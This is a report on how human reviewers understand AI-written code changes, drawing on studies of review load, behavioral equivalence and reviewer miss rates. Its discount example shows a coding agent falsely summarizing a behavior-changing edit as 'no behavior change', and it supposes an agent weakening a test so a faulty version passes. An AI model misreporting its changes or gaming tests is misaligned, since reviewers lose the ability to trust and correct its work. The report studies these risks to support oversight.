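# Showing human reviewers what AI-written code changes do

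## Code review and the growing volume of AI-written changes

In code review, a programmer reads a change someone else made to a program before it joins the project's shared code. The practice began as a lighter alternative to code inspection, in which people with fixed roles went through the code together in a meeting. Today it mostly happens on a web page, where one person proposes a change and another reads it, comments and approves it. Until recently, people wrote nearly everything on that page. AI systems now write a large and growing part of it, faster than people can read it, and reviewers still have to work out how each change will affect what the program does.

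A project keeps its code in a repository, a store that records every past version. To change the code, a programmer edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes, with a title and description, submitted for review before it joins the shared code. The reviewer sees the change as a line diff, the standard display, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises, until someone merges the pull request into the shared code or the author drops it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same routine, but at Meta a "diff" is the submitted change itself, and merging it is called "landing" it.

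Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the programmers expect. The suite usually runs automatically on every pull request, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought of.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Earlier AI assistants suggested code while a person typed, so that person had at least glanced at each line as it was added. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it.

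Developers usually name finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code, but DX, a company that sells developer-productivity tools, cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects. Reviewers also judge whether the design solves the right problem and fits the rest of the system. They learn how other people's code works, which helps when something breaks while the author is away. Finally, review assigns responsibility. One developer in DX's own research would not hand the final review to an AI because "my approval puts my name on it", but such an approval is useful only if the reviewer understood the change.

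AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI work too large or difficult for them to check unaided. Reviewing an agent's pull requests is an everyday example of such supervision, and it is easier to study than most because the work leaves a written record and anyone can run the program.

### A small example

Suppose a shop's checkout code takes 10% off any order that comes to 100 or more. Someone asks a coding agent to move the discount rule into a helper function, a small named piece of code that other parts of the program can call. This is a refactoring, meaning a reorganization of code with the intention of leaving its behavior unchanged. The old code looks like this, with `s` standing for the sum of the prices:

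```python
def checkout(prices):
    s = sum(prices)
    if s >= 100:
        s = s * 0.9
    return s
```

The agent produces this:

```python
def apply_discount(s):
    if s > 100:
        return s * 0.9
    return s

def checkout(prices):
    s = sum(prices)
    return apply_discount(s)
```

The reviewer does not normally get the two versions laid out whole. The pull request has the line diff:

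```diff
+def apply_discount(s):
+    if s > 100:
+        return s * 0.9
+    return s
+
 def checkout(prices):
     s = sum(prices)
-    if s >= 100:
-        s = s * 0.9
-    return s
+    return apply_discount(s)
```

Above it sits the agent's summary: "refactored, no behavior change".

The summary is wrong. The old comparison, `>=`, means "at least", and the new one, `>`, means "more than". An order of exactly 100 used to cost 90 and now costs 100. Every other order costs what it did before, so tests that use orders of 50 and 200 pass on both versions.

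The diff shows both comparisons, six lines apart. But it marks nine lines as added or removed, and eight of them are what a reviewer would expect to see when a rule moves from one place to another. The ninth, which contains the slip, is marked the same way. Many reviewers would still catch the slip in a change this short. They would be less likely to catch it in an 800-line pull request where most of the lines really did only move, and they would already have read in the summary that there is nothing to look for.

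The reviewer needed one line saying that an order of 100 cost 90 before the change and costs 100 now. A careful person could work this out from the diff, but the test result and the summary both suggest otherwise.

### How much more there is to review

The sharpest figures from a single company are Meta's. Adams and colleagues report that the number of significant lines of code in each change landed by a person rose 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer per month rose 51%. They put more than 80% of that growth down to agentic AI. Taken together the two figures would mean that each developer now sends out about three times as much code as a year earlier, although the paper does not do this sum and the figures may not cover exactly the same set of changes. Over the same period the share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands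 of changes waiting. (Meta's response has included letting an automated system approve and merge some low-risk changes.)

These trends come from one unusual company, and they do not show what would have happened without the agents. Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026), make the best attempt to answer that question in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Their data come from Jellyfish, a firm that provides companies with an analytics platform for tracking their engineering teams' work. The data cover code submissions, calendars, task tickets and the use of AI tools.

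Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted AI tools at different times. In outline, they take the change in an outcome, such as the number of pull requests, at a firm after it adopts, and subtract the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. The difference is the estimated effect of adoption. This works only if outcomes at the early adopters would otherwise have moved in step with those at the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the time a firm needs for security checks, legal approval and pilots varies a lot for reasons unrelated to its growth. That seems mostly reasonable, but a firm in a hurry might both buy the tools sooner and write more code anyway, which would make the estimates too high.

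The paper has changed as its data have grown. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, and a November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. This report takes the revision's results from Woodruff's (2026) newsletter essay, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November revision, per Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
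| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | no significant rise; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | longer | +56.1% |

In both versions, the amount of code written rises much more than the amount of finished work. The August version also reports far smaller effects for the older AI assistants, with 12% more lines and 5% more pull requests, and neither increase was statistically significant. Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that teams using agents took on bigger tasks. If tasks had grown, a count of them would understate what those teams get done.

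*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports the same shrinkage in a different population, more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together increased commits, which are saved increments of code, by 180%, but increased the number of projects by only 50%.

For agents, Chen and Stratton identify review as the bottleneck. By August they had shown that reviews took longer and drew more comments, and that a larger share of changes needed revision. According to Woodruff's account of the November numbers, changes wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer to pick them up, and the review then takes 58.5% longer. Firms have shifted labor toward review, with review labor up an estimated 43.4% and coding labor down 22.7%. Bug reports per developer have not changed significantly.

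Two days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the growing volume of AI-written changes by approving them without properly reading them, but withdrew the claim on seeing these results. The essay now attributes the gap between code written and work finished to reviewers catching bad changes and sending them back. That surely explains some of the gap, since comments and revisions rose. But the same gap would appear if agents wrote wordier code for the same task, or if good changes sat in the queue, and the headline numbers are not enough to tell these causes apart. Woodruff also sensibly cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages.

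Hiring more reviewers would help less than it might seem, because people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data. Few people are familiar with any given part of a system, and others need time to learn it.

Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. In their model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its present pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. The exact values of such a projection are not reliable, but it shows how strong the incentive to speed up review will be. Woodruff points out that a firm can respond by helping people understand changes faster or by loosening the rules for approval. Either response shortens time to approval, so a manager watching that number could not tell which had happened.

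*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations already rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. In addition, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure may be inflated. The sponsor's interest is a less likely explanation for the low confidence.

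### What reviewers say has changed

Telemetry can show how long a review took, but not what the reviewer was doing. The fullest source on that is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a Microsoft study by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for heavy review loads, and then surveyed developers across a large software company in July and August 2026, where 2,590 people responded. About 9% of the people they emailed gave usable answers, and developers fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to reply.

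Of the 322 respondents who got the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said AI tools dealt with small faults and left them free to think about larger ones. The shift is also partly a necessity, since there is too much code for anyone to read line by line. More than half (56%) said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem.

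The discount example shows a problem with this shift. Moving the rule into a helper function is sound design and what the requester wanted, so a reviewer who focuses on design and intent has good reason to approve the change, even though it contains a one-character error. Newman and colleagues found that 40% of respondents encounter subtly incorrect code more often than they did before AI-assisted authoring, while 26% encounter it less often. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

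Large pull requests make this worse. Of the respondents, 47% said the pull requests they face are too large at least half the time, and 60% said this happens more than it used to. Reviewing less thoroughly than they would like had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. These answers are compatible with the Harvard data, in which reviews got longer and drew more comments, because a reviewer can spend more time on a change than before and still feel that it needed more.

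Asking the author about a change helps reviewers less than it used to. In the survey, 49% of respondents said they more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify their changes, and interviewees described colleagues who passed review comments to an agent and passed its answers back. Reviewers used to decide how closely to read code partly based on who wrote it, but one interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's work would get.

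The survey answers most relevant to designing a display are about how well pull requests are explained. 47% of respondents said that descriptions now lack needed context less often than before, and 20% said more often. But 42% said they more often spend extra time making sense of poorly explained pull requests, and 25% said less often. Newman and colleagues asked the two questions separately, and different respondents may have been thinking of different changes. One plausible explanation is that models now write long, orderly descriptions that fill in the background but still leave the reviewer unsure what the code does.

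Newman and colleagues tested four measures of AI use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not, though most users thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to the tools, so the result does not show that the tools fail. It does count against the idea that adopting them is enough by itself to relieve the load.

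Wider adoption would also change little at this company, where 82% of respondents had already used AI for review. Newman and colleagues asked 996 people what they use it for. The most common answer, at 79%, was to understand the pull request and guide their review, well ahead of having it write review comments. Many reviewers already read a model's explanation of a change before they approve it.

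## What it means for a change to alter behavior

The summary in the discount example, "refactored, no behavior change", is false because a customer can place an order of exactly 100. If the shop sold only gift cards at 30 each, no order could come to 100, so the same summary would be true. Whether a change alters behavior therefore depends on which inputs the program can receive. It also depends on which of the program's effects people observe. A debugger, which displays a program's internal steps, would show an extra function call in the new version for every order, but nobody outside the program can see that call, and programmers do not count it as behavior.

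A usable definition has to fix both things. Let X be the set of permitted inputs, and let O(v, x) be everything an observer can see when version v runs on input x. The old and new versions are equivalent, relative to X and O, if

O(old, x) = O(new, x) for every x in X.

A behavioral difference is an input x in X for which the old and new code produce different values of O. If X is all possible orders and O is the price charged, the change to the discount code has behavioral differences only at orders that total 100. If X contains only the two totals in the test suite, 50 and 200, the change has no behavioral differences.

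Researchers count different things as behavior. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021) traces the standard definition to Opdyke, who required only that the same inputs give the same outputs before and after a refactoring. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, also count errors, externally visible state and timing. One of their examples is a Python list that converts every string added to it into a `Word` object. An automated refactoring tool deleted one of the list's methods, and afterwards the list held ordinary strings without raising an error. Printing the list gives the same text before and after the change, but printing the type of each element gives different results.

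O can also include only part of what a function returns. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) describes a function that should trim a box by a fixed margin but leaves the height untrimmed. Fixing the bug changes the height, but a caller that reads only the width gets the same number before and after, so the two versions are equivalent for that caller.

A testing tool is limited to an O that it can record. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool that has a language model write tests and runs each one on both versions. The tool counts a behavioral difference if only one version raises an error, if both raise errors of different types, or if neither raises an error but the outputs differ.

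This leaves out many changes in behavior. Two errors of the same type count as the same, even if one message is helpful and the other is gibberish. Hu and colleagues also strip incidental details such as timestamps from the output, and drop any test whose result varies when they rerun it. These steps keep the tool from reporting many meaningless differences, but they can also hide a change that gets a timestamp wrong or makes a stable result vary from run to run. The tool also misses changes to data that no test prints, and it skips pull requests that touch only tests or configuration.

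### Six hard cases

Renaming a variable inside a function, say from `s` to `total`, normally changes nothing for anyone who runs the program. A rename can change behavior when something outside the edited code looks up the name. Oliveira and colleagues show a diff in which a refactoring tool renamed a Python method from `__new__` to `get_instance`. Python looks for a method called `__new__` whenever it creates an object, so after the rename Python no longer runs the renamed method at that point.

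A change in the order of results is harder to judge. Suppose a function returns all the customers in a city, and a new version returns the same customers in a different order. If the documentation doesn't specify an order, the new version still conforms to it, but behavior changes for a caller that treated the first customer as the oldest account. Programmers call this pattern Hyrum's Law: with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior, regardless of the documentation. Abseil, Google's open-source library project, gives the example of programs that use the jumbled order of one data structure as a source of random numbers and would break if that order became regular.

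A lot of code can come to depend on behavior that was never guaranteed. The C++ sorting function `std::sort` does not guarantee the order of elements that compare as equal, yet a couple of thousand tests at Google depended on that order, according to LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization*, a design document for a widely used C++ library. Production systems can also depend on such behavior. Kennelly (2025), in *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, describes a Google hash function (which turns data into short numeric keys) whose documentation warned that the algorithm might change. Engineers still came to rely on its exact values for stored cache keys, which made the function harder to improve. One defense is to vary the unguaranteed behavior on purpose. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes test builds that shuffle elements before sorting them, so that code relying on the order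 of equal elements fails early.

Some changes in behavior cannot break a caller. *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) describes a refactoring after which a program that could print either AB or BA prints only AB. The two versions are not strictly equivalent, but a caller that worked with both orders will still work.

Replacing an algorithm with a slower one changes behavior even when the outputs stay the same, because users wait longer and systems with time limits may time out. Comparing outputs normally misses this. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022) reports a test in which the original C++ sort, given a comparison rule designed to make it slow, made 2,773 comparisons on 100 elements and 10,262,323 on 6,400, or about 3,700 times as many comparisons for 64 times the data. Speed can also be part of a function's specification. The C++ standard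 limits how fast the sort's worst case may grow, and LLVM's sort exceeded that limit as late as version 13.

If someone adds a log line that records each customer's home address, the function's callers see no difference, but anyone who can read the logs does. The change matters most to the customers, who may never find out. Oliveira and colleagues instruct their model to treat added logging as potentially behavior-changing, but elsewhere in the same instructions they count logs only "if the API contract includes them", where the contract is what the documentation promises callers. That seems the wrong test here, because an interface's documentation rarely says which personal details will stay out of the logs.

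A one-line dependency upgrade changes the version number of a library the program uses. The project's own code stays the same, but its behavior may change wherever it calls the library. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, found a pull request in scipy, a scientific computing library, after which the same data gave an entropy (a measure of spread) of 2.5285 instead of 2.3588. A project that upgraded to a version with that change could start reporting different statistics, even though its reviewer would have seen only a new version number.

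Weakening a test changes behavior for the developers who rely on the test suite, even though the program stays the same and customers notice nothing. Suppose the shop's test suite requires an order of 100 to cost 90, and an agent edits that test to accept any price up to 100. The suite exists to reject bad versions of the program, so those versions are in effect its inputs. Given the version with `>`, the old test fails and the new one passes. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a change to tests may have to preserve the meaning of the checks as well as the behavior of the application.

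Specialists also find such cases difficult. For *SemaDiff*, Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had three people independently label 183 Java commits as behavior-changing or not, and the three then met to debate 41 of them. Fifteen of those added functionality without changing what the program already did, for instance by making a private method public. The three decided to count every addition as a change, which is reasonable, but a different convention would have reversed those 15 labels.

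### Changed, intended, acceptable

Reviewers often fold three questions into one: did behavior change, did the author intend the change, and is the change acceptable?

Suppose a display shows the reviewer the line that was missing from the discount diff: an order of 100 cost 90 before and costs 100 now. The reviewer then knows that behavior changed. The request was for a refactoring, so the change was presumably a mistake, but the two prices alone can't establish that. Whether the change is acceptable depends on what discount the shop advertises, which is probably not recorded in the repository. If the shop advertises 10% off orders "of 100 or more", the new code overcharges people. If it advertises 10% off orders "over 100", the old code gave a discount the shop hadn't promised, and the change happens to correct that.

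Most of the possible combinations occur in real projects. Pradel compared versions of four Python libraries before and after pull requests, and behavior actually changed in all the cases below.

| What changed | Intended? | Acceptable to the developers? |
|---|---|---|
| scipy's entropy result, in a pull request meant to support more array types | No | No, they fixed it |
| The last digits of a scipy result, in a pull request meant to improve precision | Yes | Yes |
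| A pandas grouping that used to crash on missing values and now works, in a pull request meant to improve speed | No | Yes, it removed a bug |
| A scipy statistical test that now fails on lists of extreme integers | No | Tolerated: they confirmed the bug but judged it too rare to justify the repair |

The log line that records home addresses could be an example of the missing combination, if a programmer added it deliberately for debugging and the company's privacy rules forbid it.

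Pradel's tool, Testora, sorts differences into "intended" and "unintended" by comparing them with the pull request's description. The label "intended" also covers differences that the model judges minor or that arise only from improper inputs, so a reviewer can't conclude from it that the author wanted the result. When Google's engineers changed `std::sort`, many of the tests that broke were golden tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. According to *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, such tests show only that output changed, and the engineers found the migration almost impossible to automate because they could not tell which changes the users wanted.

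Verification researchers sometimes define equivalence in terms of what the code is meant to do. Full equivalence, as Charalambous and colleagues define it, requires both versions to give the same result on every input, including those where the old version had a bug, so every bug fix fails it. Conditional equivalence requires the same result only on inputs where the old version satisfied some stated property. In the discount example, if the property is "orders of 100 or more get 10% off", the old version satisfied it at 100, so the new version must also charge 90. It charges 100, so it fails. If the property is "only orders over 100 get 10% off", the old version violated it at 100, so the new version may differ there and passes. The same change can therefore pass or fail depending on the property, which a person still has to choose.

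### Why no program can decide equivalence for all programs

It would be convenient to have a tool that takes any two versions and always answers correctly whether they are equivalent. No such tool can exist. The argument starts from the halting problem: Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can examine every program P and correctly report whether P will ever finish. Now take any P, with its input fixed, and write two functions:

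```python
def old(n):
    return 0

def new(n):
    return 1 if finishes_within(P, n) else 0
```

Here `finishes_within(P, n)` runs P for at most n steps and reports whether it has finished, so it is easy to write and always gives an answer. If P never finishes, `new` returns 0 for every n, and the two functions are equivalent. If P finishes after 5 million steps, `new` returns 1 from n = 5,000,000 onward, so the functions differ. A tool that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given P finishes, and Turing showed that this is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every property of behavior that some programs have and others lack.

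Running the same two functions on n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually expose a difference if there is one, but no number of matching results can prove that there is none, because there are always larger values left to test. For this reason, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* advises reviewers to describe passing tests as evidence about the behavior tested, without claiming equivalence.

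The theorem rules out a tool that works for all programs, but tools can still work for particular ones. If the shop uses whole-number prices and caps orders at 1,000, a computer can try all 1,001 possible totals in an instant and find the single difference. Trying every input quickly becomes impractical, since a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs.

For simple enough code, a tool can check whole groups of inputs at once. The comparisons in the two discount versions split the totals into three groups: below 100, exactly 100, and above 100. Within each group, each version follows a single path, so a tool can compare two formulas instead of trying every number. *PASDA* (2023) describes such a method, which labels each group as equivalent, different or unknown. A single differing group proves that the versions differ, but to prove them equivalent, the tool must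 show that they match in every group. Two versions of a program also tend to share most of their code, and *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) reports a general belief that this makes comparing them easier in practice than verifying a program from scratch.

Charalambous and colleagues built a checker that may fail to prove that two equivalent programs are equivalent but should never prove equivalence for two that differ. On a benchmark of paired C functions, it produced no false proofs and found nine pairs that the benchmark wrongly labels as equivalent. The proofs compare behavior only on inputs for which both versions finish, so they can miss a change that makes the program hang.

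## What reviewers catch and miss when they read diffs

No tool can determine in general whether two versions of a program behave the same, so on most projects a person still reads the line diff and judges. Researchers have studied how well this works in two ways. Some study records of past reviews, which come from real work but don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. Others plant faults in a change and count how many people find. These experiments give a miss rate, but the reviewers are working on unfamiliar code, usually with many more faults than a normal change contains.

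### What review comments are about

The 14% figure that DX cites comes from Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft as they reviewed changes, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They also classified 570 comments from 200 recorded discussions by hand. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing. But only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) proposed improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts. Most of the defect comments concerned small logic errors, such as a corner case the author had forgotten, and six concerned high-level problems.

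In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 defects found in nine industrial reviews and 371 found in 23 student reviews. They use "defect" more broadly, to include anything that makes code harder to understand or modify. Defects of this kind, which don't affect visible functionality, made up 75% of what the reviewers found. The Microsoft result is closer to this if we count only the comments that reported a defect or proposed an improvement, since about two-thirds of those were about improvements.

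Both studies count what reviewers wrote down, so a low share of functional defects could mean that programmers had already fixed most of them before review, or that reviewers didn't see them. Bacchelli and Bird lean toward the second explanation. Several of their interviewees complained that reviewers comment on formatting because it is easy, and one senior developer had seen this happen in reviews that missed security problems.

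The reason they give is that finding a defect takes more understanding than suggesting a better variable name. The surveyed programmers said that, of all the purposes of review, finding defects requires the most understanding. Of those surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. In the interviews, the difficulty that came up most clearly was understanding the change, particularly the reason for it. Reviewers read the description, tried running the code and emailed the author, and 20% to 40% of the time they asked in person. Some didn't find the descriptions very useful. One said that authors may describe one change while making several, so a description like "refactored, no behavior change" could be wrong even before coding agents.

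### Large changes and fast reading

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) provides the best experimental evidence on the effect of change size. Fifty people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed one small and two large changes to an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. They read the changes as ordinary side-by-side diffs in a browser. The changes already contained a few faults, and Baum and colleagues added more, then asked participants to look only for correctness errors. The reading speeds in the table are calculated from the average times and the number of lines displayed.

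| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Faults present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Lines per ten minutes | 37 | 205 | 87 |
| Share of faults found | 59% | 35% | 35% |

Some faults were harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single type, a call that passes two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of 50 people (76%) found it. In change A, 9 of the 25 people who reviewed it as their first large change (36%) found the first of its two such faults. The small change always came first, so tiredness might explain some of the drop. But the gap was about as big for people who reviewed change A last, which suggests that tiredness played a minor part.

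These numbers fit a common rule of thumb about reading speed fairly well. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, which cites the 2010 book *Making Software*, a reviewer finds roughly one defect per ten minutes during the first hour, as long as the pace stays below about 50 lines per ten minutes. Only the small change stayed under that limit. But speed can't fully explain the results, because people went through change A more than twice as fast as change B and found the same share of the faults. Much of change A was moved code, which people can probably skim with less risk of missing a fault.

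Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the large changes overloaded people or whether people put in less effort per line. Time spent reviewing was the best predictor of the total number of faults a person found, with about one more fault for every extra 15 minutes. The participants chose their own pace, so this is only a correlation, and careful people may be both slower and better at finding faults. Still, at 50 lines per ten minutes, an 800-line pull request would take two hours and 40 minutes to review, and the size of changes at Meta has doubled in a year. This helps explain why so many reviewers say they read less thoroughly than they would like.

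*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) covers 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files, drawn from 182 open-source projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate holds throughout, ten more files cut the odds by about 60%. Comments measure only visible attention, since a reviewer may have read a file carefully without commenting on it.

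*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested the obvious remedy of splitting a change into smaller parts. Reviewers raised fewer false alarms but did not find more defects.

### The last file and the distant line

GitHub and most other review tools list the changed files alphabetically. Bacchelli (2022) reports in slides that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of observed reviews, and that almost 40% of moves between files went to the next one in the list. File names therefore have some influence on what reviewers read while they are fresh.

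*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examines the effects of file order using both pull request records and an experiment. Across 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, later files received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. This alone doesn't show that reviewers miss more in later files, because projects may name files in ways that put trickier code near the top.

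To deal with that problem, Fregnan and colleagues had 106 people review a change of five similar-sized files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for about half of the participants. One of the faults was nearly the same as the slip in the discount example. According to a comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 would get a 10% discount, but the code tested for a level greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount.

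When the file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found this fault, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The odds of finding it (the number who found it divided by the number who didn't) were 64% lower in the last position. The other fault was a missing `break` statement, which made the program run on into code meant for a different case. It was found by 52% when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference small enough to be chance. Position had a clear effect on only one of the two faults, so the 64% drop does not show how much worse reviewers do in general at the bottom of the list.

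Even when the file with the discount fault came first, 39% of participants missed the fault, which may be the more worrying result. The change was small, and the rule was written a few lines above the code that broke it. Of the 106 participants, 30 found neither fault. Participants also had little sense of how file position had affected them. The first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet 73% said position had made no difference to whether they found the discount fault.

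Whether any of this leads to bugs in released software is much less certain. Rahman and colleagues checked whether the next pull request to touch each file was a bug fix. It was for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. The correlation between position and later fixes was 0.022, close to zero. The measure is also crude, because it treats the next change to a file as a sign of a missed bug if a commit message contains a word like "fix" or "error", whatever was fixed. By that standard, more than half of all files had missed bugs. The rate was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and above 60% for those with two or three, which contradicts the usual advice to keep changes small. I would put more weight on the experiments, because the researchers knew where the faults were.

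Some faults are hard to see wherever the file comes in the list, because they are spread across the code. Baum and colleagues call a fault "delocalized" if knowing several parts of the code is necessary to find it or makes finding it much easier. The discount slip is delocalized because neither `>` nor `>=` is wrong by itself, so the reviewer has to remember the old comparison while reading the new one. In a real refactoring, the two lines could easily be in different files.

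To see whether memory matters for such faults, Baum and colleagues gave 45 of their participants a standard test in which people memorize letters while doing arithmetic. Participants with higher scores tended to find more delocalized faults (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match), but scores had no relation to finding the other kind (−0.01). A good memory seemed necessary but not sufficient for doing well on delocalized faults. The association is modest and could have other causes, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a display could help by putting the two relevant lines next to each other.

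Ordering the pieces of a change more sensibly might do some of this. Baum and colleagues theorized that a good order keeps related pieces together and supplies information before the reader needs it, and they tested this on the two large changes. With files kept whole, people found a median of 8.7 faults per hour in the best order and 5.5 in the worst, but only 18 people made that comparison and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second comparison, which allowed the order to mix pieces from different files, people did better with the better order by the median but with the worse order by the mean. When asked which change was more complicated, 26 participants chose the badly ordered one and 13 chose the well-ordered one. Many people gave up partway through, more often with a bad order, which could have hidden a real effect. It is plausible that better ordering helps people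 find faults, but there is no good evidence for it yet.

### When the code is AI-written

All the experiments so far used code that people wrote, or at least code that participants had no reason to think came from a model. Reviewers might treat AI-written code differently because they know where it came from, and they might understand it less well because nobody on the team wrote it.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested the first possibility by recording the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. In two of the files, a label marked some of the code as the output of a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced it. The label was false, since all the code came from open-source projects and dated from before October 2021. Other participants saw each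 labeled passage without its label, so any difference must come from the label rather than the code.

Eye trackers record the pauses during which a person takes in what is on the screen and the jumps between those pauses. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long jumps suggest skimming. Participants looked at labeled code for longer, about 15 seconds (60%) more for a 25-line passage, though there was no meaningful difference for very short passages. But the length of their jumps did not change. Many participants said they had read the labeled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only read it for longer.

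That conclusion seems a little too strong. Jump length is a narrow measure of thoroughness, and a person who pauses longer at each line may well be thinking harder about it. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped. Participants may have spent some of that time comparing the code with the prompt. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they had used the prompt, either to check that the code did what was asked or to learn what it was for.

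Twelve participants also said they applied different criteria to the labeled code, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those with more trust expected the logic to be right and looked at style and consistency, while those with less trust checked the logic. A reviewer who expects the logic to be right could easily miss a changed comparison.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested the second possibility in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote a solution to one small Java task alone, produced a solution to another with the help of an LLM chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four small changes in each participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, such as an off-by-one error or a reversed condition. Participants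 then had to find the changes, which they had not known they would be asked to do.

| | Code they wrote | Code they produced with an LLM | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted changes found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per change found (adjusted average) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The larger gap is between the second and third columns, which differ in whether the participant had worked on the code. It isn't a gap between human and AI code, because an LLM had also written the unseen solution in two of the three tasks. Prompting, testing and correcting the code evidently taught participants a fair amount about it, though less than writing it did. Of the planted changes they found, participants said they had recognized 59% from memory in their own code and 34% in the code they had produced with the LLM.

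Someone reviewing an agent's pull request is in the position described by the third column. The person who instructed the agent is probably somewhere between the second and third, since an agent that edits files and runs the tests by itself leaves that person less to do than a chat window does. In an exploratory analysis, participants who took more of their code from the model, and who copied more of the task description into their prompts, were slower to find the planted changes.

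The drawbacks of using the LLM were small in this experiment. It saved about ten minutes of programming per task, and the later search took only about half a minute longer than in self-written code, although people also missed more. But each task was a single method, and the search came soon after the programming. Three participants saw little or no difference in understanding on tasks this small but expected the difference to grow with larger tasks, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

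Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that a model's own mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones, because a model produces likely-looking code even when the code is wrong, whereas a person's mistake often shows signs of the confusion behind it. Neither experiment can test this, since researchers chose the faults in both.

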